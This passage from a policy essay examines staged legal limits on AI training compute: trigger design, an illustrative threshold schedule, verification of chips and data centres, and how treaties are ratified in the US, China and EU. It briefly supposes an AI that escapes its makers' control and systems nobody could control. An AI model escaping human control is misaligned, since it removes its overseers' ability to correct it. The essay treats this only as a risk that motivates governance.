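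A readiness trigger gives opponents an easy way to stall, because no verification method is perfect and a government can always ask for one more trial. The law could reduce this problem by setting the standard in advance, such as the ability to detect an undeclared cluster of a given size within a given time, and by appointing the assessors before anyone knows the result.

*AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in the South Korean newspaper The Korea Times, proposes the opposite order. The slowdown would come first, to allow time to build verification, independent testing and a system for monitoring incidents. Binding rules and an international enforcement body would follow. This order makes sense if verification will take longer to build than the world can safely wait. But the early slowdown would rest on promises that nobody could check, so a government that doubted its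 rival would have little reason to begin.

Whether to wait for rivals is even more disputed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every state to join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China a similar six to seven months behind, but argues that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. If American developers held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would also wait longer for something to copy.

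The estimates are more compatible than they look, because ChinaTalk considers a slower pace and delayed releases, while Scher and colleagues consider a complete halt. A country that keeps developing AI can preserve its lead over a follower that depends on it, but if it stops, any follower that can make progress by itself will eventually pass it. The United States could therefore start the register, the licences and a moderate slowdown without China, and reserve the participation trigger for a ceiling below the computing power its companies already use.

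A simple game shows why that last step needs more than goodwill. Each of two countries gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and none if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone brings 4 points, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If racing alone brings only 2, because an AI that escaped control would harm its own maker too, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. So even when both see the danger clearly, each needs evidence that the other is holding back.

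A common ceiling might be easier for China to accept than an aggregate cap based on past use, which is another reason to put the ceiling before the cap in an international scheme. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten restrictions to bring about a mutual deal. The ceiling would let Chinese companies catch up to the same limit as American ones, while the cap would preserve the American advantage.

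Progress has been slow and narrow. In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Two years later their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American Treasury secretary did not expect this to affect the competition between the two countries. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability fell to a ninth between those two agreements.

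### Combining the triggers

A law can use several triggers together, and the timing of the next stage depends heavily on whether the law requires all of them or any one. Suppose the triggers are a successful capability test, a working method of verification and the consent of a rival. If each has a 70 per cent chance of happening by a given year and they are independent, there is a 34 per cent chance that all three happen by then and a 97 per cent chance that at least one does. A scheme that requires all of them will usually be late, while one that accepts any of them will usually be on time but may start before it can work.

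A scheme could set a fixed date for the next stage to begin unless the legislature votes to postpone it. A test result or an incident could bring the stage forward. Opponents would then have to win a vote to stop the stage, and preventing a vote would no longer be enough. As the carbon schemes showed, this protection is strong only if stopping the schedule takes broad agreement.

A government could bring in a ceiling on training compute on a set date and suspend it later if its main rival had not adopted a similar one. This would be easier to start than a ceiling that took effect only after the rival had acted, though companies would spend the first months lobbying to have it suspended.

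### A schedule with numbers

The following illustrative schedule is meant to prevent new models more capable than one that took 10^26 FLOP to train on the day the law passed. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. It also holds the hardware cost of 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million, although chips would probably become cheaper.

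| Years after the law passes | Stage | Compute for the same ability | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Register of runs above 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | $70 million |
| 1 | Licences above 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $23 million |
| 2 | Per-run ceiling begins | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $7.8 million |
| 3 | Ceiling falls | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.6 million |
| 4 | Aggregate cap added | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $860,000 |
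| 5 | Ceiling and cap fall | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $290,000 |

From year 2, the ceiling has to equal the figure in the third column, so it must start at about a ninth of the compute needed when the law passed. If a legislature wrote 10^26 FLOP into the law and applied it two years later, the ceiling would allow models equivalent to those from a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the time the law passed. By year 5, the same ceiling would allow the equivalent of 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

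The other thresholds must change too. In year 5 the ceiling is below the original licensing threshold, so no legal run would need a licence unless that threshold were lowered. If the aggregate cap started at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in year 4, it would cover about 40 runs of the largest permitted size that year and, if unchanged, about 120 in year 5.

By year 5, the hardware time for an illegal training run would cost less than many houses, and the regulator would have to watch thousands of organisations. The schedule gives governments a few years in which control is fairly easy, and they would have to use that time to find something better, such as limits on chips or a reliable way to make models safe.

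The timing of reviews also matters. If the limit is cut once a year, the models that developers may train improve threefold, measured in compute, between cuts. The limit would drift that far between the yearly meetings in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, and ninefold under a two-year review like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Heim and Koessler have suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the drift to about 20 per cent. A law could get the same result by automatically cutting the limit by 17 per cent every two months and using reviews only to correct the rate.

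Like a fixed price, this schedule would let developers rush to train huge models before the limit began. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP just before year 2 would match one of 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. A temporary ceiling from the first day, set near the size of the largest run so far, would prevent the rush and still let developers work at their current scale.

### Would the ladder be too slow?

People who expect superintelligence soon think a schedule like this would take effect too late. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that the time to act is short and shrinking, and that tests before release do nothing about the central danger that companies are trying to build systems nobody could control. On this view, developers would get closer to building such systems during a year spent on registration.

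The stages are harder to time when AI systems help to build their successors. *Radical Optionality* notes that engineers at some frontier developers already report that current models write most of the code for the next ones. If this speeds up progress, AI could advance far more between stages than the drafters assumed, and people are bad at planning for self-reinforcing growth. In the illustrative schedule, if progress were tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first ceiling would have to be 10^24 FLOP, one-eleventh of the planned level.

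Scher and colleagues add that delay could make a later ban impossible to enforce. Chips may spread to more places, and new suppliers may weaken the few points at which governments can control chips. A slow first stage might produce a well-run register but leave too many unmonitored chips for a ceiling to work.

The argument for staged limits is that an immediate ban may never become law, and limits that start this year would protect more people than a ban no government adopts. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades, but he sees an advantage in small steps because each can create pressure to close loopholes and get other countries to follow.

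How strong this reply is depends on three guesses. Call the chance that governments adopt an immediate ban p, the chance that they adopt a ladder q, and the chance that the danger arrives before the ladder reaches its ceiling x. If both policies work once they bind, the ladder is the better bet when

q(1 − x) > p

Suppose a ban has a 5 per cent chance of being adopted and a ladder has a 40 per cent chance. The ladder is then better unless the danger has more than an 87.5 per cent chance of arriving first. If the ban's chance rose to 20 per cent, perhaps after a serious accident, the ladder would be better only if the chance of the danger arriving first were below 50 per cent. People who disagree about staging may therefore have the same fears about AI and disagree mainly about how likely each measure is to be adopted.

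A government could use both policies, although the formula treats them as alternatives. A register of chips and runs would let it enforce a sudden ban much faster than it could without one. The draft SAFE AI Act already pairs early emergency halts with slower duties. A staged law could go further by letting the regulator skip directly to the ceiling, provided the legislature confirmed the decision within a few months. The temporary ceiling would limit the damage if the regulator hesitated.

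A power to skip stages would worry developers, who could lose an expensive training run at short notice, and a nervous government might use it too readily. But without it, the scheme would have to move through the stages one at a time, even after everyone agreed that the danger had arrived.

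## Verification: what parties could check before they agree to be bound

A government that obeys a limit on training compute could fall behind a rival that only pretends to. If the rival's secret models gave it a lasting military or economic lead, the honest government would have done better to stay out of the agreement. Barnett expects countries to accept a long pause only if they are confident that their rivals are pausing too.

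Carbon agreements have less of this problem. A country that hides some of its emissions saves its companies money and makes the climate slightly worse for everyone, but the extra emissions do not make it a threat to its neighbours. Other countries can therefore tolerate imperfect statistics and some cheating.

The earlier game between two countries can show how much better the checks on compute need to be. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that a country gets T points if it cheats and its rival does not notice in time. If the rival does notice, it starts racing again and each gets 1. With a probability p that the rival notices in time, cheating is worth on average

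(1 − p)T + p

Holding back is worth 3, so cheating does not pay if p is greater than (T − 3)/(T − 1).

| Points for successful cheating | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (a small gain, as with carbon) | 5% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 (a lasting lead over the rival) | 78% |

The points are invented, but they show why checks that are good enough for carbon emissions may be far too weak for AI. The checks also have to detect a forbidden training run before it ends, because nobody can prove afterwards that every copy of the model has been deleted.

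Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure monitored data centres follow the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each task, they list the measures suggested in the eight international proposals mentioned earlier.

### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors have the most options once they know where the chips are. Seven of the eight proposals would station inspectors on site. Five of those would also install tamper-proof cameras, and four of those five would add power and network meters and chips that report their own activity. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved runs would be extremely hard to hide if inspectors could also question employees.

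A power meter can show that chips are busy, but not what they are computing. Repeating a declared training run can confirm the developer's account of that run, but it can't rule out another run elsewhere.

Some of these tools are much closer to use than others. Human inspection depends more on permission than on new technology. Some recent chips already support *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The United Nations brief warns that this is probably not secure against every state. It also reports that experts disagree widely about chips with built-in checks that rival governments could trust. In June 2025, optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. A year later, Barnett still described chip monitoring as early work that had to move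 beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

Koopmanschap and Barten still think this task is solvable because, as a crude fallback, governments can switch off any chips whose use they can't verify, and inspectors can check that the power stays off. This would be expensive, since idle chips earn nothing. Better monitoring would therefore help mainly by letting customers keep using AI services during a pause, which would make the agreement easier to accept.

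The United Nations brief describes a simpler first step. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. The brief describes this as technically feasible, but the check depends on the cloud company's honesty and does not cover developers that own their chips.

### Following new chips from the factory

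New chips are easier to track because their supply chain is narrow. ASML makes the key lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative at a comparable scale.

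An inspectorate could register each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally keep chips within the monitored system, and would stop production at any factory whose chips inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a regime would be technically sufficient today. If tracking broke down, governments could halt all production, because so few factories make the chips. A secret factory for frontier chips is not a realistic worry for the next few years, since it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

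Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. A register that covered only foreign suppliers would miss chips made in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. The missing chips would still be a small share of the global total, since Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

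### How much outsiders can already locate

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' computing power. The number of physical chips is different because a newer chip can count as two or more H100s.

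Parties may know who owns AI chips without knowing which buildings house them. Epoch AI had located an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI chips as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, according to its *Methodology*. The share was 44 per cent in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 26 per cent at the end of March, when Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten report an older figure of 15 per cent from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites in November 2025, when the world total was about 15 million H100-equivalents.

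The missing half is absent mostly because Epoch AI relies on public sources and looks for large, recent sites, mainly in the United States, not because it is hidden. A government could order companies to declare the rest.

Parties would find it harder to estimate how many chips remained unaccounted for after everyone had declared theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain even after further tracing. Together, those chips would have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by this measure. If gathered in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

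Sales estimates are too imprecise to show whether those million chips are missing. A million is 5 per cent of the total, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the upper bound of most of its estimates is about twice the lower bound. Manufacturers' delivery records would be far more exact, and governments could compare them with what owners declare.

Satellite images are better at showing how large a site is than what it is used for. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimates the site's power from the cooling units. It expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Building permits can confirm the estimates, though many governments do not publish permits online. Neither source reliably shows who is renting the chips or whether the renter is training a model.

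### Why undeclared sites are the weak point

Lowering the legal threshold does not make a monitored chip harder to watch, and a factory can register chips one at a time. But unknown data centres become harder to find as they get smaller, because outsiders have less to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that finding them will be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Six of the eight proposals they reviewed rely partly on satellites, but none assesses how well its measures would work against ever smaller sites.

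Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to an estimate based on a single open study by Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Some large data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so satellites may miss them even above 10 megawatts.

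The table adds the time each size of site would need for a training run, at 40 per cent of top speed.

| Size of site | Power | What images show | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Usually a large cooling plant | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Cooling like that of other commercial buildings | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9½ months | 79 years |

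A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to verify than one of 10^24. A single site too small for satellites to find reliably would need at least nine and a half months to exceed the higher ceiling, which gives informants and investigators time to find it. The same site could exceed the lower ceiling within days or weeks. This is a serious drawback of the low ceiling that Scher and colleagues prefer. Proposals with higher ceilings would gradually face the same problem, because algorithmic progress would make smaller runs dangerous and the ceilings would have to come down.

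The number of sites to check also grows as smaller data centres are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, electricity records would not narrow the search much either, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

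All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that it could conceal an undeclared facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Whistleblowers and human intelligence matter most for finding such sites, but outsiders can hardly judge how well they would work.

Good tracking of new chips would make undeclared chips much easier to find. Inspectors would need to look only for chips that existed when the agreement began, because no new ones could reach an undeclared site.

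### Which losses of control governments could reverse

Governments that do not want a limit today might want one later. Barnett examines what could make a limit impossible by then, and three of his pathways involve hardware.

| What goes wrong | Barnett's rating | Possible recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult to reverse | Find and consolidate them, with strong political support |
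| Governments lose track of new production | Difficult to reverse | Bring the additional factories under control |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of declared chips | Reversible | Inspect more closely, or switch the chips off |

He is more pessimistic about existing chips in his text than in his ratings. If those chips spread among many owners, he writes, the loss "might be effectively irreversible". He thinks governments could more easily recover chips concentrated in a few hidden facilities. He gives his harshest rating, "almost impossible", to other kinds of loss, such as the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

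Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the amount outside them matters more than the share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the stock tripled again while the untracked share fell by half, the untracked amount would still grow by 50 per cent.

Barnett wants governments to start identifying chip stockpiles now and to require that new chips work only if they report their location. He would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases and steer them towards renting from cloud companies. Small buyers would lose some independence, and the large cloud companies would gain customers. He would accept these drawbacks early because, he argues, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments might recognise the threshold only after passing it.

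### Military sites, trade secrets and private companies

Many governments would hesitate to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because inspectors can verify much of an arms treaty by counting missiles but cannot learn what chips are computing by counting them.

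For sites that stay closed, Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of the power supply and records of chip deliveries. Governments could use these to estimate how many chips a site might hold, so they might agree to exempt small military sites. The exemption would have to be very small, because one exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under ten months (see table).

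Verification could expose trade secrets even at civilian sites, and according to the United Nations brief, a data centre's location and capacity can reveal strategic information. The parties could use instruments that measure only power and network traffic, or do the most sensitive work in neutral data centres that they build and guard together. Both sides would also have to examine the monitoring equipment to check that neither had built in a way to spy on the other. Instruments that reveal less provide weaker evidence of compliance, so negotiators would have to give up some secrecy to gain confidence that the limits are being followed.

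Monitoring would also put private companies under surveillance when they had done nothing wrong. The brief replies that airlines already check passenger lists and banks already check customers' identities, and that its notification scheme would at first apply only to large training runs. This is persuasive while the rules cover a dozen developers, but would be much less so if a lower threshold brought in thousands of small data centres, which are also the hardest for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse legal and commercial obstacles, but accept that these may stop verification before the technical limits do.

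Governments could test some verification methods before they sign. Barnett recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are, which they could do through their new AI dialogue. Each could then compare the other's list with its own satellite images. Epoch AI has already estimated from outside that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Such a comparison could expose a false statement about a large site but could not prove that the list included every small one.

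## Ratification: who must consent, and how a few states can block

The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres without asking their legislatures, but a treaty limiting training compute would need legislative approval. **Signature** shows that a government accepts the text and means to seek approval at home. It does not commit the state to the limits, though a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. **Ratification** commits the state once the treaty **enters into force**, which usually happens when a stated number or kind of states have ratified it.

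Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force can take many years. Seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that opened serious talks (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). Governments then took three years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another year to bring it into force. A compute ceiling chosen at the start of an eleven-year process would be out of date long before it took effect.

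### Three ways for the United States to join

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Senate elected in November at 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so from January 2027 it would need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. If three Republicans were absent, it would need 65 votes, including at least nine Republicans.

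The president must also want the treaty. He decides whether to send it to the Senate, and he can still decline to ratify it after the Senate has approved it. No majority in Congress can force him to submit or ratify it.

Congress can instead approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did for the North American trade agreement of 1993 and for a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers. The law needs only a simple majority in each house, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which again means 67 senators, as well as 290 House members. The Democrats have at least 259 in the House. Even an override would only put the limit into American law, because the president would still have to join the agreement.

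The third route is an executive agreement, which the president makes alone. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016.

| Route | Who must approve | Republican senators needed if all 100 vote | What it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | 11 | The United States; companies usually only after Congress passes a further law |
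| Agreement approved by statute | President and both houses | 4, to end debate | The United States and companies |
| Executive agreement | President | None | The United States; companies only as far as existing law allows |

A treaty counts as federal law, but American courts often refuse to apply one directly until Congress passes a law to carry it out. A ceiling with inspections and fines would almost certainly need such a law, which would give the House a say as well. An executive agreement could not create those fines. A 1961 law also bars the president from agreeing to limit the armed forces or their weapons in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authorisation from Congress. If a compute limit covered the Pentagon's models, opponents would probably invoke that law.

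Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the AI companies' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate the technology urgent. Koh, once the State Department's chief lawyer, has long considered the division into three routes too rigid. His 2017 essay *Triptych's End* argued that a president may also make agreements that fit existing law and that Congress has supported more generally. By that reasoning, the United States could probably promise to share incident reports or the locations of data centres without a new vote in Congress. A ceiling on computing power would be harder to promise this way, because no existing statute clearly allows the president to forbid a training run for being too large.

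**Leaving** an agreement is easy whichever of the three routes was used to join it. In 2002 President Bush took the United States out of a missile defence treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years earlier. President Trump left the Paris agreement in his first term, President Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again in his second. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO unilaterally, but no court has ruled on whether Congress can do that.

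If Congress passed a statute capping training compute, the cap would remain US law after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed it. The president could enforce it half-heartedly, however. Once the treaty was gone, companies would also have a strong argument for repeal, because their foreign rivals would no longer face the same limit.

### Consent in China and the European Union

In China, the cabinet negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. The Communist Party's leaders control the outcome, so a treaty they want is unlikely to fail, but they can also delay ratification indefinitely. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it.

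If China's leaders signed a compute treaty, the US government could be fairly sure that Chinese ratification depended only on those leaders. China's leaders could not be as sure that the US Senate would consent, and might wait for its vote before ratifying. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to submit their ratifications on the same day.

The European Union's procedure has more steps. The Commission negotiates, and the Council, which represents national governments, approves the result. It usually needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also consent to most important agreements. It approved the Council of Europe's convention on AI by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*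 (2026). (The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation, with more members than the EU.)

The EU joined that convention without its member states, which it can do when EU law already governs the subject. A compute treaty might not qualify, because the AI Act excludes military uses. A treaty that covered military data centres would go beyond EU law, and every member state might then have to ratify it. The EU has applied most of its trade agreement with Canada since 2017, although several national parliaments had still not ratified it years later. A similar arrangement could put a compute limit into effect early, but any country whose parliament then refused to ratify the treaty could end the arrangement.

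### How many states are enough?

The drafters of a treaty choose the rule for its entry into force, which determines who can block it. Three environmental and arms control treaties used very different rules.

| Treaty | Rule for entry into force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled gases | In force after 15 months |
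| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force after seven years |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | All of 44 named states | Still not in force |

Under a percentage rule, a country can block a treaty alone if the other countries' combined share falls short of the threshold. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, needed ratification by enough of those countries to cover at least 55 per cent of the group's emissions. The United States had 36 per cent, so the treaty could take effect without it. But once the United States refused, Russia's 17 per cent became indispensable, because the remaining countries had less than 47 per cent between them. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

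The test ban's list includes every state that took part in the negotiations and had a nuclear reactor. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but nine on the list are not among them. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The total American share is higher, because the five exclude other large American owners, such as xAI.

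- Under Montreal's rule, the United States would have a veto, because everyone else together owns at most 29 per cent. China would not. The treaty could enter into force with the United States and any ten other states.
- Under Kyoto's rule, the result would be the same, except that the United States would need 54 partners instead of ten. Counting only countries that have a frontier developer would make the American share slightly larger.
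- Under the test ban's rule, each named state would have a veto. A list of countries with a developer above 10^25 FLOP would contain the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

These shares depend on counting chips by the nationality of their owner. If the treaty counted them by location, American-owned chips in the Gulf or Malaysia would count towards the host country's total. In early 2025 Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Counting by location would not change who has a veto under the first two rules. The parties would also need to set a reference date for the figures, as the Montreal Protocol did, because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that shares could shift during the negotiations.

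A percentage rule could therefore let the treaty take effect without China, and American senators would be unlikely to vote for a treaty that could bind the United States and leave China free. To give China a veto, the threshold would have to exceed 95 per cent of computing power, measured by ownership, and any group of states with 5 per cent could then block the treaty too.

Naming the essential states is more direct, but the list has to be short. If each named state had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 per cent with 44 states, 66 per cent with eight and 90 per cent with two. Including the countries that dominate the chip supply chain would be difficult because one of them is Taiwan, which China claims and would be unlikely to accept as a party to a treaty between states.

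The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model for compute than any of the three in the table. It could enter into force once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other countries had ratified it, which happened in 1970. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. A compute treaty could name only the United States and China and require perhaps ten others. Neither power would then be bound without the other, and no third country could hold up the treaty.

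Developers might move to a country outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting their trade with members in the gases it controlled, and a compute treaty could do the same with chips. But Bernabei and colleagues expect countries that are still building an AI industry, such as Saudi Arabia and South Korea, to hesitate over a regime led by the United States. They quote a French government commission that accused Biden's executive order of "reinforcing American dominance".

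### What the Senate has accepted and refused

In July 1997, five months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy. In the same resolution, the Senate opposed any treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution was not binding, and President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998. But the protocol set no limits for China and India, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

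The Senate defeated the test ban in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with only four of the 55 Republicans voting in favour. Unlike Kyoto, the test ban would have applied the same rule to every country. Critics doubted that the monitoring network could detect very small explosions and that American weapons would stay reliable without tests. A ceiling on training compute would invite both kinds of doubt, especially if the ceiling were low and therefore harder to verify.

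In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. The amendment, which governments agreed to in 2016, adds hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. These climate-warming gases replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. Democrats had 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans voted for the amendment.

Several things had changed since 1997. A 2020 law signed by President Trump already required the United States to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, so the amendment added little to what companies had to do. The main American producers wanted it because they sold the substitutes and it would eventually restrict trade with countries that stayed out. China and India also had limits, though on a later schedule. Senators still disliked the extra time for China, and attached a demand that the protocol stop treating it as a developing country.

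Passing a domestic limit in Congress before seeking ratification of the treaty probably helps, but it is not always enough. In 2012 the Senate rejected a convention on the rights of disabled people, even though it was modelled largely on American law. The vote was 61 to 38, five short of the required two-thirds, after opponents warned that the convention would let foreigners interfere in decisions such as whether to teach children at home.

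A compute treaty might have more in common with New START, a 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons. The Democrats held 58 Senate seats and needed Republican votes, much as they would in 2027. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. The treaty bound America's main rival equally and included inspections. Obama had also promised to spend heavily on modernising the American arsenal. A president seeking 11 Republican votes for a compute ceiling might have to offer something comparable, such as more money for military AI below the ceiling or for domestic chip factories.

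A treaty that restricts an important American industry seems unlikely to pass unless it places equal limits on the main rival. However, four votes and a resolution over 25 years are too little evidence to establish what makes treaties pass.

### Tightening a limit without another ratification

If every stage needed its own treaty, the Senate would have to approve each one. This is the usual weakness of a **framework convention**, which sets general duties first and leaves the details to later treaties called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines this two-step design for AI. The design makes the first step easier, but support for that step may not carry over to the next. The Senate approved the framework convention on climate change in 1992, but five years later it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against a protocol like Kyoto's.

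Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would put the main prohibition in the first treaty but leave the agency that enforces it to later negotiations. Governments would probably have to ratify the later agreement too, and a state that regretted the ban could stall by not ratifying it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise expects governments to divide its provisions among several treaties. Dividing them would let the US president handle some parts, such as hotlines, by executive agreement, but it would also give opponents more ratification votes in which they could block part of the plan.

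The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for change. One, called an **adjustment**, lets members tighten the limits on gases already covered. An adjustment must be proposed at least six months before a meeting. Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the industrialised countries voting. The new limit binds every member, including any that voted against it, six months after the official notice, and no legislature has to ratify it.

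Two adjustments, in 1990 and 1992, turned the original cut in CFCs into a phase-out by 1996. Members need an amendment to cover a new gas or create a new kind of duty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment, which the United States took six years to ratify.

The difference would matter a great deal for compute limits. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall 729-fold over six years. Even an adjustment takes at least a year to take effect after it is proposed, so the treaty would still need automatic cuts between adjustments.

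Adjustments can change a number in the treaty but can't add a new kind of rule. If the first treaty contained only a register, the members would need an amendment to add a ceiling, and another to add an aggregate cap or a limit on chip production. A government that wanted to avoid later ratifications would have to put a per-run ceiling in the original treaty, even if that ceiling began as high as 10^27 FLOP and restricted nobody at first. The members could then lower it to 10^26 or 10^25 by adjustment.

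Opponents would recognise that senators who approved a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would in effect be approving much lower ones that they had never debated and that a foreign majority might choose. A legislature should be wary of giving up that decision. Adjusting CFC limits changed what companies put in refrigerators, but adjusting a compute ceiling could end a major line of business or, if the ceiling was set badly, weaken a country's defence.

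When Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it told the government to speed up its own phase-out whenever the protocol's members sped up theirs. Congress thus consented in advance to later adjustments, though it could have repealed the instruction. Courts have been more cautious where Congress gave no such instruction. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that pesticide exemptions agreed at later Montreal Protocol meetings were not law that American judges could enforce, and noted the constitutional doubts about letting an international body make American law.

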